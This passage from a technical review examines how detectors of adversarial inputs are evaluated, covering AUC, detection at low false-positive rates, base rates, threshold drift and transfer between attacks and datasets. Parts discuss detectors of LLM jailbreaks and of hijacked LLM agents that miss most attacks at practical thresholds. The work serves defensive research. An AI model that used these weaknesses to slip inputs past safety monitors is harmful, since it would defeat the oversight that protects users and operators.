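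Attacks have also shifted kernel density, the companion measure to dropout uncertainty, in opposite directions in different experiments. Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of their C&W images on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the originals, as their theory predicted. Carlini and Wagner found a higher density in 80% of cases. They used a different network and the L2 form of the attack rather than the L0 form, and either difference could explain the reversal. Both figures compare an attacked image with its own original, which AUC does not do. Even so, a fixed rule that low density indicates an attack can't suit both experiments.

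### A high AUC with few detections

Even when the ranking is right, AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including those too high for practical use. A system that wrongly rejects 30% of ordinary images is useless for most purposes, yet its detection rate at that setting counts towards the AUC as much as its rate at 1%. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. In the worked model, AUC converts to detection rates as follows.

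| AUC | At 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

A detector with an AUC of 95% can still miss half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner re-created a detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues that uses the outputs of a network's inner layers. Against the C&W attack, their best version caught 81% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 28%. If its scores for clean and adversarial inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, its AUC would be about 85%, but it would catch only 19% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%.

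AUC is still the usual metric. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs for four attacks on CIFAR-10, from 88.0% for FGSM to 98.2% for PGD. If clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with the lower AUC catches 25% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with the higher AUC catches 74%.

Real scores may not have equal spread or a normal shape, and the detection rate can then be far lower than the table suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements, though for detectors of jailbreaks rather than of attacks on image classifiers. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a language model give answers that it would normally refuse. The paper tested four detectors that read the model's internal signals, using four language models and twelve families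 of attack, none adapted to the detector. On Llama-2, the detector MTK had an AUC of 94.2% against the SAA family, but it caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant for 5% false positives. Normal scores with equal spread and the same AUC would have given about 72%.

The SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. If all attacked inputs had the same score, the AUC would be the share of clean inputs that score lower, so an AUC of 94.2% would mean that 5.8% of clean inputs score higher than the attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector would then catch no attacks, and at 6% it would catch all of them. The measured curve is close to this, with detection rising from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

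The same thing happens in network security. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests network intrusion detectors on a family of attacks missing from their training data. For port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for ways in, one detector had an AUC of 94.9% but caught only 10% of the scans when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. The scans scored above most normal traffic, but most of them scored below the strangest-looking 1% of it, which sets the threshold.

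Accuracy is even less informative than AUC. If half the images in a test set are attacked, a detector that flags 20% of the attacked images and no clean ones is 60% accurate. A detector that flags every attacked image and 80% of the clean ones is also 60% accurate. The first might be useful as an extra check, but the second would reject most legitimate inputs.

### When attacks are rare

Most of the test sets described so far contain as many attacked images as clean ones, or half as many. Suppose instead that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that the detector catches 99% of attacks at 1% false positives. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detection and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, the share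 of alarms that are real (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs has a precision and F1 of 99% on a balanced test set. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, its F1 is about 2%. For half of its alarms to be real at that attack rate, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the field has yet to take it into account. Most machine-learning systems raise a false alarm on about one harmless input in a hundred, and very few get the rate down to one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that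 produced far more false alarms than its developers expected when they ran it on live data from many machines. They attributed the extra alarms to the rarity of real attacks.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUC of 87.9% for one detector of software agents that an attacker has tricked into following the wrong instructions. With its threshold set to catch 80% of hijackings, and with 2% of runs hijacked, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

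Nobody knows what share of the images sent to a real classifier are adversarial, and one in 10,000 is only an illustration. The share can also change faster than the frequency of a disease, because an attacker can send a thousand altered images in an afternoon. A balanced test set still works well for measuring detection and false positive rates, since neither depends on the share of adversarial images. But it is a mistake to treat precision, accuracy or F1 from such a test as a forecast of how the detector will perform in real use.

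Small test sets limit how low a false positive rate can be demonstrated. If a detector makes no false alarms on $n$ clean images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

### When clean inputs change

Whoever deploys a detector has to set its threshold using the clean inputs available at the time. Suppose the detector in the worked model is then used on a new collection of images, where clean images score one standard deviation higher. At the old threshold, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 26%. If the scores of attacked images rise by the same amount, the AUC on the new collection is still 99.8%, so a paper that reported only AUCs would show no change. If both sets of scores instead fall by one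 standard deviation, the detection rate drops from 99% to 91%, which is harder to notice in use because false alarms nearly vanish.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured such a shift by setting thresholds for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and applying them to prompts from real users. MTK's false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. In the worked model, these rates correspond to shifts of about 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. The increase may be partly because MTK uses other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so it rates Dolly prompts as especially harmless.

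On Llama-2, setting a new threshold on real prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate to 5.4%, but its average detection rate over the twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%. When false positives were limited to 1%, the detection rate was 12.5%. The average AUC was 93.5% regardless of the threshold.

### Choices made before the test

Dropping misclassified images, as Ma and colleagues did with about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set, can make a detector's false positive rate look too low. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1% of the clean images the network classifies correctly and 20% of those it misclassifies. The published false positive rate would be 1%, but the rate on all clean images would be 3.9%. The 20% is invented, but difficult clean inputs do tend to set off detectors. The detector of hijacked agents with an AUC of 87.9% flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and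 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be hard. An alarm on a misclassified image is useful in a system meant to catch errors in general, but the test of such a system should include those images and count the alarms as successes.

How researchers choose a detector's settings can also inflate its score. Arp and colleagues warn against choosing parameters or thresholds on the test data, because the final score then partly reflects the luckiest of several tries. Ma and colleagues avoided this, but they chose the number of neighbours using examples of all five attacks. If they kept that number for the test in which the detector trained only on FGSM, as seems likely, then the supposedly unseen attacks had a small influence on the detector's design. The effect is probably slight for LID, whose AUC changed little with the number of neighbours, and could be larger for kernel density, which was more sensitive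 to its bandwidth.

A random seed can act as a setting too. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, and the seed determines which ones. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with 50 seeds on each of four language models. The seed in the published configuration had the highest average AUC on three and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why. On the model Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference bank changed.

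Rescaling the test data can hide a shift. In the worked model, standardising a new dataset's scores with that dataset's own mean and spread brings the false positive rate from 26% back to 5%. A detector in use can't do this for a new attack, because it doesn't yet have a set of those attacked images to calculate the mean and spread from. In their test across attacks, Ma and colleagues describe the new attack's data as "standardized by scaling so as to fit the training data", which could mean this procedure or a harmless one.

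The code that Ma (2018) released as *lid adversarial subspace detection* supports the harmless reading. It records the smallest and largest value of each feature for the training attack and reuses them for the new attack. A line that would have standardised the test data by their own mean and spread is disabled. However, the code finds the smallest and largest values before it sets aside 20% of the images for testing, so the test images slightly influence the scaling. Arp and colleagues count this kind of preparation as data snooping, which they found, at least in part, in 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. Here it affects only the two extreme values of each feature, so it is unlikely to explain much of an AUC near 99%.

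### The clean original in the comparison batch

The published LID tests compared each attacked image with a batch of clean images that included its original. Ma and colleagues write that for a new, unknown image, the batch should consist of normal training images. The released code also includes the original in the batch, because it takes the attacked images and the clean batch from the same positions in the list.

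If the original is left among the possible neighbours, it could reveal that a point is adversarial, a clue that no detector in use would have. Point B in the earlier example had neighbours at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, and an LID estimate of 8.5. Adding its original at a distance of 0.4 makes the four nearest distances 0.4, 3, 3.5 and 3.8, which lowers the estimate to 1.6.

But Ma's code discards the nearest neighbour of every image before it computes the estimate. It has to do this for clean images because each one's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. For an attacked image, the same step removes the original in any layer where the original is the nearest neighbour. That is likely in the early layers, where a small change to the pixels has had little effect. In the last layers, where the attack has moved the image towards another class, some other image may be nearer. The code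 then removes that image instead, and the original can stay among the 20 or 30 neighbours used in the estimate.

An image from outside the batch has no copy of itself there, clean or altered, so the code would discard a real neighbour instead. If point B had a fifth neighbour at 4.1, losing the one at 3 would raise its estimate from 8.5 to about 15. With 20 neighbours the change would be much smaller, but it would affect both clean and attacked images and could shift their scores relative to a threshold chosen on the original test.

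It isn't clear from the paper and the code whether the original's presence raised the published AUCs, since the discarding step removes the most obvious clue. The code may also differ from the version behind the published scores, because Ma changed the networks in September 2018, after the paper appeared. To settle the question, someone would have to rerun the test, comparing every test image, clean or attacked, with a batch of unrelated clean images.

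## Experiments that change only the attack

A detector with a near-perfect matched score may recognise adversarial images in general or only the output of one attack program. Changing the attack while keeping the images and the classifier the same helps to show which. Some researchers retrain the detector for each attack, which tests method transfer, while others train it once and apply it unchanged to the other attacks, which tests detector transfer.

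### Retraining a Fourier detector for each attack

In their critique of AutoAttack, Lorenz and colleagues retrained one simple detector for each of six attacks. The detector, which Harder and colleagues had designed, uses the two-dimensional Fourier transform. This splits an $N \times N$ grid of numbers $X$, such as one colour channel of an image, into waves:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k) = \sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}\, X(m,n)$$

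The magnitude of $\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k)$ is the strength of the wave that completes $l$ cycles in one direction and $k$ in the other. The detector keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases, which give the positions of each wave's peaks. One version takes the image's colour channels as input, and another takes feature maps, the grids of activations inside the classifier. A logistic regression or a random forest then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones.

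In a row of four pixels that all have the value 0.5, the fastest wave, which alternates between high and low at each pixel, has a strength of zero. If an attack adds 0.03 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.03 from the second and fourth, the wave's strength rises to 4 × 0.03 = 0.12.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the version that uses feature maps and logistic regression. The last column is the attack success rate under detection (ASRD), the share of images on which the attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. For BIM, the ASRD is 99.37% × 3.00% = 2.98%.

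| Attack | Fools the classifier | Detection rate | F1 | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 100.00% | 99.01% | 0.00% |
| BIM | 99.37% | 97.00% | 97.65% | 2.98% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 97.67% | 96.70% | 2.31% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 98.00% | 98.00% | 2.00% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 54.33% | 54.42% | 45.67% |
| C&W | 100% | 52.67% | 53.29% | 47.33% |

AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W all fooled the classifier every time, but the detector did little better than chance on DeepFool and C&W. On a balanced test set, the false positive rate is $2T/F_1 - 1 - T$, where $T$ is the detection rate and $F_1$ is the F1 score. This gives 2% for AutoAttack and 45% for both DeepFool and C&W.

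ASRD does not count false alarms. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the image-only detector missed 0.33% of DeepFool examples, but by the same formula it flagged more than 99% of the clean images. Lorenz and colleagues print an asterisk instead of an ASRD for that result.

The size of the changes probably explains most of the gap. A change's energy, the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, is proportional to its squared L2 distance. On a 32×32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance about 5.3 times the C&W average, and so about 28 times the energy. Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so the added energy stands out there. Lorenz and colleagues call AutoAttack with this budget "unrealistically strong". They also tried other budgets, but even with the best one, AutoAttack did worse under detection than other existing attacks.

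DeepFool and C&W can be detected, because multiLID scored 100% on both after retraining. The failure to detect them came from the Fourier features. The difference between the two families of attack also grows with image resolution, because fixed-budget attacks become easier to detect on larger images.

### From simple attacks to C&W

Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors they tested to be significantly less effective than previously believed, even when the attacker used the C&W attack without knowing about the detector. One of the six, from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), is a small second network attached to the inner layers of the classifier. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of C&W examples, with a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, despite trying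 several optimisers, settings and starting points, so a better version may be possible.

For each convolutional layer, a detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li uses principal component analysis to re-express the data along the directions in which they vary most, then gives the result to a linear classifier. These classifiers form a cascade that accepts an image only if all of them do. In the original test, on ImageNet and against the older L-BFGS attack, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. After Carlini and Wagner retrained it on C&W examples, it caught 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10.

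False alarms build up in a cascade. Six independent classifiers that each flag 37% of clean images would together flag 94%. The complete cascades flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. But the dataset and the network changed along with the attack, so it isn't clear how much of the drop C&W caused.

Other detectors did better against the stronger attack. Gong's and Grosse's networks caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. After retraining on C&W examples, they caught about 98% of those on MNIST. Dropout uncertainty caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

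### The same attack with different settings

The same attack can produce very different examples depending on its settings. Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that C&W examples made with high attack confidence get past an LID detector trained on examples with confidence zero. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* then examined whether training the detector on high-confidence examples would solve the problem.

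They used the networks and code that Ma and colleagues had released, kept the same settings of 20 neighbours and batches of 100, and attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images. They trained a separate detector for each attack at each confidence level. They also trained detectors on all five levels together, which gave five times as many adversarial examples. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

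| Confidence ($\kappa$) | C&W: AUC | C&W: detection rate | EAD: detection rate | C&W: detection rate after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 42.92% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 60.38% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 46.87% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 44.33% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 41.27% | 41.65% |

The first AUC almost exactly matches the 98.94% that Ma and colleagues published, so the experiment reproduced their result. At a confidence of 20, however, the detector missed more than half of the C&W examples, even though it had been trained on examples made the same way.

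Higher confidence requires a larger change to the image, which would make the image easier for a Fourier detector to detect, but it made detection harder for LID. This is probably because a high-confidence image lies well inside the region of the wrong class, where its activations resemble those of genuine members of that class. Whether a larger change helps a detector therefore depends on which features the detector uses.

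The EAD results show that LID's detection rate is sensitive to details such as how the attack measures distance. EAD generates many candidate images and keeps the one closest to the original. The table's figures are for the version that measures distance by a combination of L1 and L2. When Lu and colleagues used L1 alone, detection at confidence zero rose from 43% to 65%.

The detection rates are reported without false positive rates, and a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. If the scores of clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 83% and a detection rate of 43% imply about 6% false positives. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell from 99% to 83%, so the detector got worse at ranking adversarial images above clean ones.

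Training on a mix of confidence levels cut detection of low-confidence C&W examples from 89% to 45% and AUC from 99% to 84%. Logistic regression has only one weight for each layer. If low-confidence and high-confidence examples need different weights, the fitted weights would probably favor the higher levels, which supplied four fifths of the adversarial examples. A more flexible classifier might avoid this. *NeuroTrace* trained one detector, a graph neural network, on six attacks and reports at least 99.75% accuracy on each, though it didn't vary attack confidence.

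### Detectors trained only on FGSM

One of the better-known results on detector transfer is a success, although transferring a detector should be harder than transferring a method, because the detector gets no examples of the new attack. Ma and colleagues trained an LID detector on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and applied it, unchanged, to four other attacks. Training on FGSM instead of the attack being tested lowered the AUC from 98.94% to 93.32% on C&W, from 95.87% to 89.93% on JSMA, and from 99.78% to 91.61% on BIM-b, which runs for a fixed number of steps. On BIM-a, which stops at the first misclassification, the AUC hardly changed, falling from 82.51% to 82.30%.

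The detector was trained on FGSM, where its AUC was 82.38%, but it did better on C&W. Ma and colleagues suggest that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. If C&W raises LID at the same layers as FGSM, and by more, then weights learned from FGSM should work well on C&W. Detection still drops considerably at strict thresholds. If scores for clean and adversarial inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 98.94% corresponds to catching 82% of attacks at 1% false positives, and an AUC of 93.32% to catching 42%.

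Lee and colleagues repeated this test for LID and their own Mahalanobis detector, using two networks and three datasets. They tuned each detector only on FGSM examples and compared the results with those from matched training. The table shows AUCs averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset.

| Detector | Tested on | Matched training | FGSM training | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
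| Mahalanobis | BIM | 98.6% | 97.9% | 1.8 points |
| Mahalanobis | C&W | 91.9% | 90.4% | 5.4 points |
| Mahalanobis | DeepFool | 88.1% | 80.8% | 23.5 points |
| LID | BIM | 96.1% | 81.9% | 41.1 points |
| LID | C&W | 82.9% | 76.3% | 11.7 points |
| LID | DeepFool | 83.3% | 70.5% | 25.1 points |

The Mahalanobis detector lost very little on BIM and C&W. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, it scored slightly higher on C&W after training on FGSM (87.95%) than after training on C&W (87.31%). This may be partly because it learns little from attacks. It computes the class averages and the covariance matrix from clean images, and uses adversarial examples only to set the weight of each layer and how far to shift the image before scoring. This can't be the whole explanation, because LID also learns little more than one weight per layer and lost far more.

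The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell most for DeepFool on SVHN with the ResNet, from 95.73% to 72.20%. LID's AUC fell most for BIM on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, from 96.89% to 55.82%. BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps, so detection may not transfer even between similar attacks.

A third detector combined kernel density with the network's confidence in its top label. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, its AUC on BIM was 96.80% when it was trained on BIM but 3.10% when it was trained on FGSM, which means it usually scored BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than unattacked ones. Ma and colleagues had seen the same reversal with dropout uncertainty.

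### Transfer tests in 2025 and 2026

*FeatureLens* (December 2025) describes a detector that computes 51 numbers from an image's pixels. Most of them describe the image's frequencies and the strength and direction of its edges. The paper tests three standard classifiers that use these numbers and compares them with two other detectors. HSGL compares which units of the network images activate, and AaD ("Attack as Detection") measures how hard it is to change an image's label with a further attack. One of the test sets is DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy and AUC, in per cent, for detectors trained on C&W.

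| Detector | C&W (matched) | FGSM | PGD | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, support vector machine | 98.40 / 99.16 | 98.25 / 98.37 | 98.35 / 98.71 | 88.79 / 97.97 |
| FeatureLens, neural network | 99.50 / 99.93 | 99.00 / 99.79 | 99.30 / 99.89 | 86.17 / 99.19 |
| HSGL | 98.42 / 98.99 | 84.13 / 83.17 | 83.21 / 82.19 | 86.30 / 85.38 |
| AaD | 89.98 / 88.39 | 83.65 / 82.61 | 83.10 / 81.40 | 85.84 / 85.17 |

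FeatureLens lost almost no accuracy on FGSM and PGD. HSGL had a similar score when the training and test attacks matched, but it lost about 14 points of accuracy on FGSM and 15 on PGD. Since all the detectors were tested on the same attacks, transfer must depend on the detector as well as on the pair of attacks.

On DAmageNet the neural network's accuracy fell to 86% while its AUC stayed above 99%. It still scored attacked images above clean ones almost every time, but its threshold for separating them no longer fit. In the matched test the network misclassified 0.5% of a balanced set, so it wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean images. If that also held on DAmageNet, it caught only about 73% of the attacks. A new threshold would recover most of the lost accuracy, but setting it requires examples of the new attack.

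These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lorenz and colleagues. FeatureLens relies heavily on frequencies and reaches up to 99.7% accuracy on C&W, whereas the image-only Fourier detector of Lorenz and colleagues had an F1 of 48% on C&W with logistic regression. The images and attack settings may explain the difference. The attacked images may also have gone through a step, such as resizing or saving, that the clean ones did not. A detector that recognised such a step would transfer very well between attacks. A good check for this would be to run the clean images through the attack program with the size of the change set to zero.

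*NeuroTrace* (April 2026) trains on three attacks that use the classifier's gradients (FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD from AutoAttack) and tests on three that don't, and also does the reverse. Accuracy ranged from 96.67% to 100%, and every AUC was at least 99.78%. This is good evidence that one detector can detect attacks that search in very different ways. However, all six attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and none was a minimal-perturbation attack.

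The test sets in this experiment also appear to be small, since all of the percentages fit a test with 30 adversarial and 30 clean images. A detector that catches all 30 attacks could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The paper reports detection rates at 1% false positives, but with 30 clean images, the threshold must be one that none of them exceeded.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (October 2026) trained their detector for vision-language models on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks. Across three datasets and three models, the 36 AUCs ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%.

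| Tested on | Matched training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| C&W | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% |

AUC fell least on AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD. It fell most on Flow, which warps the image instead of adding to its pixel values, although Flow was the easiest attack to detect when the detector had been trained on it. An AUC of 92.8% is still far above chance, but if clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it means catching about 40% of attacks at 1% false positives, compared with 92% for an AUC of 99.6%.

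The score on C&W may be better than it would be on the standard version of the attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran C&W with a confidence of 10 and a fixed value of 5 for $c$, the constant that balances the size of the change against the strength of the error. They didn't search for the smallest $c$ that works, so the attack probably made larger changes than necessary.

### Which attacks transfer to which

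Training a detector only on FGSM or PGD measures transfer in only one direction. Metzen and colleagues tested every pairing of five attacks in both directions, on ten ImageNet classes. The attacks were FGSM and the L2 and L-infinity versions of BIM and DeepFool. The table gives the detector's accuracy on balanced test sets, so guessing would score 50%.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | BIM, L-infinity | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
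|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| BIM, L2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

FGSM and the L-infinity version of BIM are nearly interchangeable for training and testing a detector. Accuracy falls further when a detector is trained on BIM with one distance and tested on BIM with the other, to 61% in one direction and 74% in the reverse. The detectors trained on DeepFool did well on every attack, but the one trained on FGSM reached only 61% on DeepFool with L2 distance. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones, where a stronger attack is one that fools the classifier on most images and is harder to detect.

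In an experiment with a single attack, detectors trained on small perturbation budgets also worked on large ones, but those trained on large budgets often missed small ones. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the same problem with a similar detector, which also failed to detect JSMA examples after training on FGSM.

Some of this asymmetry may come from the threshold. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a large attack raises the mean to 4 and a small one to 2, and training puts the threshold halfway between the clean and attacked means. A detector trained on the large attack has a threshold of 2 and catches 50% of small attacks. One trained on the small attack has a threshold of 1 and catches 99.9% of large attacks, but its false positive rate is 16% instead of 2%. Both detectors rank images identically, so they would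 have the same AUC on any one test set.

*FeatureLens*, for example, reports 99.35% accuracy for a decision-tree classifier trained on C&W and tested on PGD, but 91.60% the other way round, though the AUCs were 99.90% and 99.80%. Metzen and colleagues report only accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the asymmetry in their results would remain with better thresholds.

A detector trained on the weakest changes may learn nothing from them. When Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the L2 version of BIM with their smallest budget, 400 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, it did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 identified the changes made with the budget of 400 with 78% accuracy, so the images did contain a usable trace that the first detector had not learned. The same could be true of other cases where retraining appeared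 to fail, including Carlini and Wagner's attempts to train this type of detector on C&W.

The direction of transfer also varies between experiments. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. The pattern on ImageNet was the opposite. They had attached the CIFAR-10 DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others, which may have contributed. They think transfer depends mainly on whether attacks are consistent in which changes they produce, out of the many that would fool the network. If so, an attack's name and distance measure are only rough guides to transfer, and a score for one pair of attacks is weak evidence about another pair.

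## Experiments that change the dataset

A detector learns partly from the clean images, which determine the denominator of the likelihood ratio $p_1(z)/p_0(z)$ regardless of the attack. If a feature hardly varies among a dataset's clean images, any attack that disturbs it produces a very large ratio and is easy to detect. The same disturbance may go unnoticed on a dataset where the feature varies freely. The handwritten digits of MNIST have a feature that hardly varies.

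### The empty border of MNIST digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on principal component analysis, with the directions ordered from the one in which clean images vary most to the one in which they vary least. Let $x$ be an image minus the average image, $u_j$ the $j$-th direction and $\lambda_j$ the variance of the clean training images along it. The detector computes

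$$w_j = \frac{u_j^{\top}x}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every coefficient a variance of 1 over the clean training images. The detector keeps only the last coefficients, starting at the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Its score is the variance of those coefficients within a single image.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small changes in directions where clean images hardly vary. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.3 along one direction and 0.00001 along another, an attack that moves an image by 0.1 along each changes the first scaled coefficient by 0.33 and the second by 10,000.

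Against FGSM, the detector had an AUC of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an iterative attack, its AUC was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every FGSM image had a score more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

A number that large probably comes from dividing by something very close to zero, and Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels in MNIST. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger black grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 principal components depend mostly on these pixels and contribute less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. Their standard deviation is therefore below $10^{-15}$ of the dataset's overall spread, about the size of a computer's rounding errors. They make up 74 of the 85 components the detector uses on MNIST.

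Ordinary attacks change pixels in the border as well as in the digit. A border pixel at 0 can only become brighter, so attacked images have slightly positive values where clean images have zeros. The detector has in effect learned that MNIST digits have black margins, and a rule that flags any image with some grey in its margin might do almost as well.

Carlini and Wagner then measured how strongly each component appears, on average, in clean images and in images altered by their own attack. On MNIST, the two sets of images matched on the early components but differed substantially on the late ones. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such margin, they found no detectable difference. They conclude that the detector is specific to MNIST.

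This conclusion holds for the C&W attack but not for every attack, since Hendrycks and Gimpel got AUCs of at least 92.8% on CIFAR-10 with their own attacks. Their FGSM step of 10/255 gives an L2 distance of about 2.17 if it moves every value, while the C&W attack changed CIFAR-10 images by only 0.169 on average. Large changes are therefore detectable in the late components of CIFAR-10 images, and on MNIST even tiny changes are detectable there because of the border.

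The C&W attack also changes MNIST images much more than CIFAR-10 images. Its average L2 distance on MNIST was 2.05, about 12 times the CIFAR-10 figure, although an MNIST image has only a quarter as many values. The typical change per value was therefore about 24 times as large. *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (2020) links the larger changes on MNIST to the larger distances between its classes. Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes both the images and the size of the attack, even with the same attack program and settings. Cropping the margins from the digits and repeating the test would show how much of the MNIST score comes from the border.

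### Other detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner ran several other detectors on both datasets. The table shows how well each one detected C&W examples when the attacker was unaware of the detector.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the pixels | works | no detectable difference |
| Kernel density | works | fails |
| Grosse's network | catches 98.5% | catches 70% at 40% false positives |
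| Gong's network | catches 98% | catches 70% at 40% false positives |
| Dropout uncertainty | catches 75% | catches 95% |

Grosse's method adds an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the ten digits and retrains the classifier. The retrained network failed to flag 1.5% of attacks but gave the correct digit for half of those, so fewer than 1% of attacks fully succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 70% of attacks with a 40% false positive rate. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUC of about 71%, and the detector would catch only 6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

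Grosse's and Gong's networks take raw pixels as input, so they could also have learned the rule about black margins. No equally simple rule works on CIFAR-10.

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the attacked images looked more typical of their assigned class than the originals did of theirs. Carlini and Wagner think it did better on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers had already resisted attacks on MNIST. But the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues, who used a different network and tuned the bandwidth separately for each dataset, measured an AUC of 91.35% for kernel density against C&W on CIFAR-10, only about four points below its MNIST score.

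A detector's score on MNIST alone is weak evidence of how well it will work on other images. Carlini and Wagner found that some detectors whose designers had tested them only on MNIST couldn't detect even FGSM on CIFAR-10. But changing the dataset doesn't always lower accuracy. LID, retrained on each dataset, did about equally well against C&W on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and dropout uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

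### The same photographs at three sizes

Lorenz and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by shrinking photographs from ImageNet and from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. They trained a classifier at each size and retrained their Fourier detector for each attack. The classifiers for the faces had to recognise one of four hair colours. The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, for the version of the detector that reads only the pixels and uses logistic regression.

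| Dataset | Size | AutoAttack | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 32×32 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 55.8 |
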